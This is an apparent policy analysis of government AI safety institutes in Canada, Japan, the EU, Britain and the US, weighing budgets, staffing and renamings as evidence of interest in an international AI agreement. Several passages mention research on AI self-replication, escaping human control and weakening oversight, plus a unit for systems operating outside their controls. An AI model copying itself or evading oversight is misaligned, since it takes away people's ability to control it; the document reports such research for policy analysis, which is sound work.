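Canada's government allocated C$50 million for an AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget, as The Logic reported. When it launched the institute that November, it announced an initial budget of C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). In June 2026, a new national AI strategy included C$50 million for the institute (Swensrude, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, 2026). This could be the original money, announced for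 the third time, or new money that doubles the institute's funding. An observer can find out by comparing the institute's yearly spending plans from before and after the strategy. Until then, it is safer to assume that the money is old.

Five-year totals also need to be divided by five. Canada's original C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year on average. If the yearly amount stays the same and prices rise 2% a year, the fifth payment will buy about 8% less than the first. The loss is probably greater for an AI institute, because specialists' pay has risen faster than most prices.

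A total may also include money for other organisations. Japan's ¥8.8 billion includes research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. The government contracted that research out to a national laboratory, so it doesn't make the institute any larger.

Whether a sum is large depends partly on the government's other spending. Takaichi said that Japan's economic package in late 2025 contained more than ¥400 billion for AI, so the ¥8.8 billion was about 2% of it. Canada's C$50 million is also about 2% of the C$2.3 billion in the new strategy, which includes C$130 million for commercialising AI research. In Japan's regular budget for fiscal 2026, AI governance receives ¥1.1 billion out of ¥502.7 billion, or 0.2%, while a single project to develop AI models for robots and other machines receives ¥387.3 billion.

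Even a government that cared mainly about safety might spend less on it than on development, because testing a model costs far less than building one. A change in safety's share of the budget from one year to the next is better evidence of a government's priorities than the share itself.

### Counting the right people

Staff numbers go through similar steps, as a government announces posts, authorises them, advertises them and fills some of them. In May 2024, the European Commission said its new AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). In early 2025, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85. In 2026, the Commission reported more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

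Most of the EU AI Office's 140 staff would be little help in checking an agreement on advanced AI. The office also promotes AI research and innovation. Just over 40 of its staff work in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. That unit and the other one that enforces the AI Act have 71 people between them (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The right staff count could therefore be 40, 71 or 140, depending on the question.

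The European Commission expects to offer about 40 more posts in the enforcement team in 2027. According to its advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts are subject to the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. An observer should therefore count them as planned posts and not yet as staff.

Part-time and borrowed staff can inflate a total too. Japan's 31 staff included people who also worked for other public bodies. But a headcount would understate Canada's effort, because the Canadian institute pays for much of its research through two outside organisations.

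Turnover can weaken an institute without changing its size. An institute that replaces ten of its forty specialists with beginners will report the same headcount but have much less experience. A leader's departure matters more because a temporary replacement may hesitate to start long projects, and foreign partners may hesitate to rely on that person. The head of the American centre resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026), and the centre still had no permanent leader in November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

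Japan's institute has a permanent head, but she is also an executive vice president of the insurance group Sompo (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work. In its status report, the institute complained that its many layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly.

A body's place in government affects both its influence and its independence. An institute that answers directly to a head of government may find it easier to get its findings into a negotiation, but harder to publish findings that embarrass that leader. When a White House office asked officials at the American centre to report to it informally, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the arrangement raised concerns about independence. The request could also mean that the White House wanted to hear more from them. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, because the centre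 has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported. If it starts again, observers could check whether it publishes results that the administration dislikes.

### Why specialists are harder to fake

A ministry can increase headcount in a week by transferring officials from other departments, but it cannot add people who know how to test the most advanced AI models that quickly. They are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than governments usually can. Other researchers can also judge their ability from their published work.

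Researchers also choose where to work. One who turns down a company's salary to join an institute has probably asked whether it will have access to unreleased models, enough computing power and ministers who listen. If several good researchers join, and stay after seeing how the place works, their decisions are evidence from people who know more about the institute than outside observers do. The EU's AI Office had some success in attracting such people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the first person to join its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

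Governments sometimes have to change their rules to hire such people. Japan's institute blamed its hiring difficulties partly on civil service rules that limited what it could offer staff, and in January officials planned to change its pay system. Few voters or foreign governments will notice a revised pay scale, so a government that only wanted to look serious would have little reason to make the change.

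Contractors can hide a shortage of specialists. The Cabinet Office admitted in its April plan that the Japanese institute lacked the staff and money to build or run its own technical tests the way the leading institutes do. The institute had published, under its own name, an automated tool for detecting harmful answers, but contractors including the electronics company NEC had developed it. The tool may work well, but when the contract ended, much of the knowledge needed to build the next one would have left with the contractors.

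Expertise is also slow to replace. A new team has to find recruits, get them security clearances and persuade companies to trust it with unreleased models. If all the experienced testers have left, nobody is left to train new ones or judge which applicants are good. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary on the American case, argues that collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. For a forecast to the end of 2028, losing a good team in 2026 could matter more than losing a year's budget, because a legislature can restore the budget with one vote.

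### Why a government might pay without wanting an agreement

All of this assumes that a bigger and better institute is evidence that a government wants an international agreement. A sceptic could accept every number above and still object that a government has good reasons to build an AI institute even if it doesn't want an agreement.

A government may fund AI testing simply because it needs to know what AI systems can do before it buys and uses them. Japan's government already provides AI tools to 180,000 of its employees, according to the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). It would want someone to test these tools even if no other country cared about AI safety.

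A government that funds AI testing may be preparing to compete, since a government that expects an arms race needs testing skills at least as much as one that hopes to prevent it. Testers who can tell whether a model would help hackers can protect their own country's networks, but they can also tell its spies which models are worth using and look for hidden weaknesses in a rival's models. Japan's plan calls for its institute to evaluate advanced AI to deter threats to national security.

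The institute may also be a form of industrial policy. Customers are more likely to buy AI products that have passed a respected test, and companies benefit if international standards resemble what they already do. The April draft defines the Japanese institute's purpose as helping to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The industry ministry (METI) put its plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), under a programme for turning research into products and services.

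If these motives are common, governments that would reject an agreement fund institutes almost as often as governments that would accept one. Suppose 80% of willing governments and 70% of unwilling governments do so. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, which raises a 10% forecast to only about 11%. The ratio could even be below 1, because a government that has given up on an agreement has more need to defend itself.

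The objection is largely right about willingness, but governments must also be able to carry out an agreement. Without people who understand how companies train advanced models, a government could neither check another country's compliance nor judge whether the proposed terms were good. It might refuse an inspection treaty it would otherwise have liked. A strong institute therefore removes an obstacle to an agreement but doesn't show that anyone wants one. The lack of such an institute is more informative, at least for a government that would have to do some of the inspecting.

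### A test of purpose

Observers can learn more about a government's willingness to cooperate by looking at what its money buys. A useful test is to ask how much of the spending would be wasted if every other government refused to cooperate. If hardly any would be wasted, the spending is weak evidence of the government's interest in an agreement. If most of it would be, the government probably spent the money because it hopes for cooperation, and the spending works as a reducible cost.

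Four kinds of spending do fairly well on this test, though none of them is perfect:

- **Joint testing** needs foreign partners by definition, but they may all be allies who already trust one another.
- **Shared standards** let countries compare their results, but they also help exporters.
- **Verification research** looks for ways to check what happens in another country's data centres. Some of the same methods could help enforce export controls against a rival that has agreed to nothing.
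- **Negotiators** with technical knowledge are useful mainly if there is something to negotiate. A government may also hire them to block or weaken an agreement.

Because of these exceptions, an observer also has to check whose cooperation the government is paying for. American verification research that depended on Chinese engineers' help would be much stronger evidence of interest in a US-China agreement than a joint American and British laboratory would be.

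By this test, most of Japan's new spending is domestic. The ¥8.8 billion is for work such as checking the safety of AI answers in Japanese, writing guidelines for AI agents and preparing to test new models. The government also asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, including five to work on matters such as safety guidelines for healthcare, robotics, finance and education, and one to work with foreign institutes. The Cabinet Office's record of its consultations includes a concern that Japan had nowhere to discuss its position on international coordination. A government preparing to negotiate a treaty would need such a place.

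Canada's institute also does mostly domestic research, including projects on detecting deepfakes and making robots safer (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, 2025). But it committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend (BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). Canada could probably have waited and read the published results for free, so the contribution suggests that it values working with Britain. Still, the contribution is only 2% of the institute's original budget, and the research would be useful even without a treaty.

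The EU AI Office mostly fails the test for a different reason. Its staff would be just as busy if nobody outside the EU agreed to anything, because the office can enforce European law against any company that offers its models in the EU, whether or not that company's own government approves. The AI Act is better evidence of what European governments would accept, because it already imposes binding duties on developers of the most advanced models and lets the office evaluate those models. The staffing numbers are mainly evidence of whether the EU could enforce such rules.

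### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

The national institutes also work together in a network that passes the purpose test more easily than any of them does alone. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to AISI's parent ministry (DSIT, 2025).

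MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" on developing methods for testing and evaluation. A name is easy to change, so what the members did before and after is better evidence. By July 2025, they had completed three joint testing exercises. Singapore and Britain led tests of models in several languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada and Australia also led joint research on the risks of AI-generated content.

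After the change, the members worked on how to run tests properly. They published points of agreement on evaluation in February 2026 and continued this work at a meeting in Seoul, which the AI Security Institute described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

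This work could be valuable to a future agreement. Suppose a treaty banned models that could help someone build a biological weapon. If American and British testers examined the same model and reached opposite conclusions, neither could prove a breach. Agreed testing methods would make such disputes rarer, and they are much less useful to a country that tests alone.

But members spend little to take part, since they mostly contribute staff they already employ. Membership also doesn't distinguish governments that want an agreement from those that don't. The United States stayed in the network while the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI and lobbied against new oversight bodies. NIST, the American standards agency, mentions countering authoritarian influence in its account of the network. A government can therefore be a member and still use shared standards to compete with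 China.

China is not a member, so even excellent cooperation within the network would be little evidence of whether Washington and Beijing could agree. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November would be more informative if the two governments paid for it. They could start by assigning named engineers to test the same model and compare their results. The project would be small relative to either country's AI budget, but each side would waste almost all the money it spent if the other didn't take part.

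## The British institute's new name and growing budget

Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, ten months before the network did. Many people took the change as a sign that Britain was losing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Observers can now check that impression against the institute's funding and work since then.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses, and ministers first wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt them safely. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was already concentrating on the risks of the most advanced systems. Sunak made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley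 summit that November.

Security was part of the work from the start. A week before Bletchley, the UK government published a paper on the risks of advanced AI that drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). The institute's founding document, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), covers cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but also chatbots that give biased advice and some experts' fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems.

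When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, the department had only one frontier AI researcher working full-time. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. At its launch, ministers had promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was an installment cost that later governments would have to pay, starting with Labour, which took power eight months after the launch.

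### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) says that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and work with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

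Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth, still its chair, said that its focus had always been security. These assurances are hard to reconcile with the new limits unless bias had never been a large part of the work. Both men had reason to play down the change, because they needed to keep the institute's researchers.

The announcement does not mention losing control of AI. In his speech that day, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but added that Britain had to reduce AI's risks to enjoy its benefits. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) was much clearer about this risk in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the danger might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people who misused them, and that Britain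 could not ignore this. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether or not they were openly released. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

The letter was still cheap talk, but it was more informative than the speech because Kyle named a specific subject that remained within the institute's remit, and he was writing to a committee chair who could question him about it later.

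### Three explanations for the new name

Some critics saw a retreat from safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had dropped the study of bias from the British institute's work. A government eager for growth might also drop other concerns that companies found inconvenient.

Kyle and Hogarth presented the name change as a clarification. They said the old name had led people to expect an institute that dealt with every harm AI might cause, when its scientists mainly studied the most serious ones.

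The new name could also have been a gesture towards Washington, where the new Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety. The timing fits, because ministers had known since November who the next president would be. The change was probably not a reaction to Vice President Vance's speech in Paris three days earlier. The same release announced a new team with the Home Office and a partnership with Anthropic, which ministers would have struggled to arrange in that time.

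Each explanation led to different expectations about what would follow:

| Explanation | Money | Staff | Research | Foreign partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retreat** | Falls, or moves to crime and cybersecurity | Safety researchers leave | Work on loss of control dwindles | Joint work with other safety institutes declines |
| **Clarification** | Stays about the same | Existing scientists stay and crime specialists join | Work on loss of control continues | Existing partnerships continue |
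| **Gesture** | Stays about the same, because a new name is cheap | Changes little | Work on loss of control continues, perhaps with less publicity | Ties with the American institute grow closer |

The institute's record can test whether the new name marked a retreat. It is much less useful for telling whether the name was a clarification or a gesture to Washington, because the government would have continued most of the same work in either case. The name may also have been both, since a government that wanted to please Washington would naturally choose one that suited what its scientists were already doing.

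### What the institute did next

| Year | Money | Work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Initial £100 million for the taskforce | The founding document lists loss of control among the risks |
| **2024** | Continued funding from the taskforce's budget | The institute tests how well models can act on their own |
| **2025** | £66 million for 2025/26, and £240 million promised for the following four years | Tests of whether models can copy themselves, a fund for alignment research and a report on trends in AI capabilities |
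| **2026** | £60 million planned for 2026/27, and an extra £120 million announced in October | A report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, and a warning to the prime minister |

The budget gave some support to the idea of a retreat. In June 2025, the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. This was more than double the earlier £100 million, but it covered four years, according to plans that DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent ministry, published in October. The institute would get £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. If prices rise 2% a year, the last payment will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget did. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

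The government would probably have cut more if it had meant to abandon the institute's main work, and spent more if it had thought the danger was growing quickly. The plan fits a government that was content with what it had, and it roughly kept the promise the previous Conservative government made in 2023.

The institute's staffing fits less well with a retreat. By late 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. It had about 200 staff in total, the figure Japan adopted as its target. These totals don't show how many people left, but no public wave of resignations followed the renaming. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in 2023, was still there as chief technology officer in December 2025 and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. A government that wanted less attention to advanced AI's dangers would probably not have given her both jobs.

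The research is stronger evidence, but observers have to allow for how long it takes. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could spread copies of itself without human help. AISI's researchers must have started work on it long before Kyle went to Munich, so it is weak evidence of the new name's effect.

Later work is more useful. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* opens with economic growth and "serious security risks", much as Kyle did, but it includes research on autonomous systems, on controlling models that may work against their users, and on alignment. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, the research fund to which Canada contributed. The institute now puts its grant funding at more than £15 million.

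In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to escape human control were improving, in a passage that the House of Lords Library quotes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the early signs appeared only in controlled experiments, and no model that AISI tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously. Ministers included this tentative finding in their publicity, though they could have left it out. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how people oversee AI systems now and how that oversight could weaken as the systems improve.

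Foreign partnerships grew too. Britain became coordinator of the international network in December 2025, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Ties with Washington are harder to interpret. A technology deal in September 2025 committed the British and American institutes to work together, as one would expect if the new name had been a gesture to Washington. But the two had already tested models together in 2024, under their old names. Washington then paused the deal in December 2025 over trade disputes, so any goodwill the new name had created was not enough to prevent the pause.

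Critics were therefore right that the institute was giving up work on bias, but any who expected it to drop loss of control as well were wrong. People use "safety" for both subjects, so the new name was easy to misread. Only loss of control matters much to a forecast of a substantive agreement, because nobody is proposing to inspect data centres for bias in chatbots.

### What the new name was worth as evidence

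A new name costs a government almost nothing. This one would have suited ministers who planned to wind down the research as well as ministers who wanted to protect it by describing it in terms that Washington liked.

The renaming still deserved some weight at the time. Suppose an observer had put the chance that Britain was giving up on loss of control at 20%, and thought a government that was giving up would be twice as likely to drop the word "safety" as one that wasn't. The observer should then have raised the estimate to 33%. The June funding was evidence that Britain was not giving up. If 30% of governments that were giving up would have promised that much money, compared with 80% of the others, the estimate should have fallen to about 16%. On these invented figures, the observer would have been slightly less worried four months after the announcement than before it.

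Even the initial alarm should have barely changed a forecast of an agreement. If an agreement needed Britain, a drop from 80% to 67% in the chance that Britain was willing would have lowered a 10% forecast only to about 8.4%. The American refusal in Paris that week deserved more attention because the United States, probably unlike Britain, can block an agreement among the main AI powers.

An observer in Munich could have learned more by asking Kyle which teams would lose money. If he had named the researchers who studied loss of control, that would have been strong evidence of a retreat from safety, whatever he called the institute.

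### The extra £120 million

The institute's budget was due to stay flat until 2030, but in October 2026 HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million. The chancellor, John Healey, included the money in the Budget he presented four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

Neither the Treasury's description of the money nor Koopman's report gives a period. The omission is awkward, because the Treasury did describe another item, research on how AI will change jobs, as £10 million per year. The £120 million is therefore probably a total for several years. How much it adds depends on how many:

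| Period | Extra money per year | AISI's yearly budget | Increase on £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two years** | £60 million | £120 million | 100% |
| **Three years** | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| **Five years** | £24 million | £84 million | 40% |

Three years is a reasonable guess, because the existing plan has three full financial years left after March 2027. The table also assumes that the government will keep paying the original £60 million a year. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years and programmes.

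The increase would be substantial over any of these periods. AISI has about 200 staff and a budget of £60 million a year, or roughly £300,000 per employee, including computing and grants. At that rate, another £40 million a year could support about 130 more people. AISI may instead spend it on computing power, which would strengthen its testing without adding staff.

The government website lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, so observers will have to check that ministry's accounts to see whether the money arrives. Anyone who looked only at the accounts of its old ministry might conclude that the government had stopped funding it. The Cabinet Office's next spending estimates, which Parliament has to approve, should be more reliable than another press release. A British government with a majority almost never loses such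 a vote, so money announced in a British Budget is more likely to be approved than money in a US president's budget request.

AISI received only part of the money that ministers now cite as proof of their concern. Koopman's list of spending on AI security, cyber defence and biosecurity adds up to £479 million, which is probably the source of the £500 million figure that the Prime Minister's Office mentioned in November. AISI's share is a quarter of the total on Koopman's list, and the largest item is £165 million for protection against biological threats.

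One of the smaller items is £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Setting up the unit suggests that the government considers loss of control a real possibility. But the unit's job is to protect Britain from systems that are already running, and Britain would want that protection with or without an international agreement.

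The October funding isn't conclusive evidence of what Kyle meant in February 2025, because by October Britain had a different prime minister and chancellor, and AI had become much more capable. Healey may have reversed a mild retreat or built on work that Kyle always meant to protect. The research that AISI published in between is better evidence than the funding for the second possibility.

### The letter of 29 November

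A month after the Budget, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times, they also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems.

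The letter was useful to Burnham. It reached him the day before the hearing, and his office published it ten minutes after its own statement on the four guardrails. AISI also had an interest in the message, because its budget depends on ministers believing the risks are serious. Observers should therefore treat the letter as, in part, a piece of Burnham's campaign for an agreement.

But AISI could not easily have written the warning on request. The institute had published research on the same problem in May and in the previous December, before Burnham was prime minister. The directors stressed how uncertain they were, which made the warning less dramatic but easier to defend. Other researchers can also dispute the directors' technical claims, which they could not do with a minister's concern.

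The letter is evidence against the idea that Britain stopped working on loss of control in 2025. An institute that had spent 21 months only on fraud and cyberattacks would have lacked the evidence and the standing to send it. The letter is weaker evidence about the prospects for an agreement. Other governments may find AISI's scientists more convincing than Burnham, but those that see AI as a race could respond to the letter by speeding up their own AI development.

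### What Britain can do and what others will accept

Britain's ability to test advanced AI now looks fairly durable. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, including one between parties. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham, a Labour leader, credits Sunak with founding it and calls it a "global asset". Burnham has also given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. A forecaster can reasonably expect Britain to have a capable testing institute at the end of 2028, whoever is in office.

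More money will not solve the institute's main weakness, which is that AI companies choose whether to let it test their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If Anthropic could do that to a respected partner with about 200 staff, it could do the same to one with 330. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might work inside the companies. A law giving the institute a right of access would improve Britain's capacity more than the £120 million will, though the government would lose some goodwill in the industry.

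A substantive agreement would also require more than testing models. AISI can measure what a model can do once it has the model, but inspectors would have to find out whether a government or company was training a forbidden, undeclared model, which takes knowledge of chips, power use and data centres. Britain could build those skills from AISI's existing teams, but a larger testing budget is not evidence that it has started.

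The £120 million does poorly on the purpose test. The offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries does better, because it is pointless unless they accept. Helping foreign officials would take up the time of scarce specialists. It could also make companies more reluctant to share unreleased models with AISI, if they feared their secrets would reach other governments. But Britain will face few of these drawbacks if it offers only general training or limits the offer to its allies.

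The offer would help a US-China agreement most if both countries came to trust AISI as a technical referee. Kyle's choices in 2025 may have made that harder. Closer work with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, probably helps AISI understand the most serious threats. It also gives Beijing an obvious reason to keep AISI away from Chinese models. If China nevertheless let British testers examine one of its most advanced unreleased models, observers would learn far more about the prospects of an agreement than they have from AISI's budget.

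## The American institute's changes of name, leadership and funding

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute now has its third name and an acting head, and it receives about an eighth as much money each year as AISI. Yet this summer it tested new Chinese models within weeks of their release, and the administration wants to more than double its budget. These facts seem to contradict one another mainly because some are evidence of whether the United States can test advanced AI, while others are evidence of how it wants to govern AI at home or whether it would accept an international agreement.

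### Three names and two remits

| Name | Stated purpose | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| **US AI Safety Institute** (November 2023 to June 2025) | To develop the science, tests and guidance needed for safe AI | Tested an unreleased model with Britain, drafted guidance on misuse and hosted the first meeting of the international network |
| **CAISI** (June 2025 to autumn 2026) | To help industry, test for security risks and resist foreign regulation | Tested Chinese models and agreed to help evaluate AI tools that federal agencies buy |
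| **CAISSI** (since autumn 2026) | The same | Published guidance on handling incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things |

The original institute was part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took office in February 2024, and more than 280 organisations had joined its research consortium by that December. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

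Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the centre's focus on testing models and finding security weaknesses, and said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the renaming as more than cosmetic, because it came with a wider effort to loosen federal oversight.

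The centre's list of tasks supports both views. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But in 2025 it acquired a diplomatic task. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current web page, says it will "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is also meant to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. When Britain renamed its institute, it dropped bias as a subject but did not tell the staff to oppose other countries' rules. The American renaming deserved more weight in a forecast because it came with this new task.

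The second renaming deserves almost no weight as a signal, because Trump's order on terminology applied to every federal body with "AI" in its name. By 30 September 2026, the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI. The centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

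### Ten, eleven and twenty-eight million dollars

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026 (which began in October 2025), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Funding stayed the same through the change of president and the first change of name, although the models the centre had to test became far more capable.

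Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instructions, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre and still follow the instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter to Congress sent with about two dozen other organisations, counted the $10 million as part of the $55 million, so adding the two figures would overstate the total.

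In June 2026, NIST's budget officials presented a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The starting figure is $1 million higher than Congress's because Congress set a limit on one named sum, whereas NIST estimated what the whole centre already received. The other $1 million probably came from NIST's general research budget, though the officials did not explain the difference in their slides. Comparing the planned $28.0 million with Congress's figure instead of NIST's would overstate the increase as 180% rather than 155%.

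The increase stands out because the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory research as a whole by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre's share of that funding would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%.

But according to the request, the expansion is meant to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI around the world and promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". NIST planned to use the centre to lead American testing, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to analyse advanced Chinese models. By the purpose test, almost none of this spending would be wasted if every other government refused to cooperate.

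The word "dominance" is only weak evidence by itself. Officials write budget requests for the White House and Congress, so even an official who cared only about preventing catastrophes would have reason to use the president's vocabulary. The list of tasks is better evidence because it describes the work the staff would do. Most of those tasks would help an administration that wanted to win a race, and several would also help one that wanted to negotiate.

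Congress had not approved the increase when NIST presented it. The House's draft spending plan gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, close to the president's request, but the slides do not give the centre's share. The Senate had not finished its version. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and on 8 November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. Congress may not have rejected the increase, since it often starts a fiscal year without a full budget and temporarily keeps agencies at about the previous year's level. The $28 million should count only as a request until a final spending law includes it.

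The amount Congress provides can differ considerably from the president's request. For fiscal 2026, the previous year, the president asked for $707.2 million for NIST's laboratory research, and Congress provided $843.9 million (Gates and Szakal) to protect NIST from cuts. This time the White House and leading members of Congress from both parties want the centre to have more, so some increase is likely, but its size is hard to predict.

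### The bill to make the centre permanent

The Commerce Department created the centre at its own discretion, and a later secretary could close it. A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

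The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits Congress to appropriate money later but does not itself provide any. The sum is less than the $28 million the administration had already requested. Obernolte called it insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the centre would need. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question of funding to endanger the bill.

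The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties want the centre to exist, but weaker evidence of how much they would spend on it, since the committee put off that decision. In July, according to FedScoop, Obernolte still expected the final figure to be close to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported his amendment.

When FedScoop reported on the bill that month, it had not advanced beyond committee approval. To become law, it would have to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. The centre still uses the name CAISSI, which suggests that this has not happened. The bill will expire if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. A new Congress could take up the same text, but it would have to start again.

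The centre's future may also become tied to a larger dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have drafted a broader bill that would give the centre a legal footing, add safety provisions for advanced models and override many state AI laws. Some members of Congress who support the centre may oppose losing the state laws. If the bill failed for that reason, it would be poor evidence that Congress had turned against testing.

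In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also wrote to the administration, urging it to set federal safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape the closed environments in which developers test them (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter is not binding, but together with the committee vote it makes the centre more likely to survive a change of president.

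### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining director of NIST.

In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that, according to an official, everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. Raman had already spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, which supports that account. But the department would also have good reason to say this if it had lost a director it wanted to keep.

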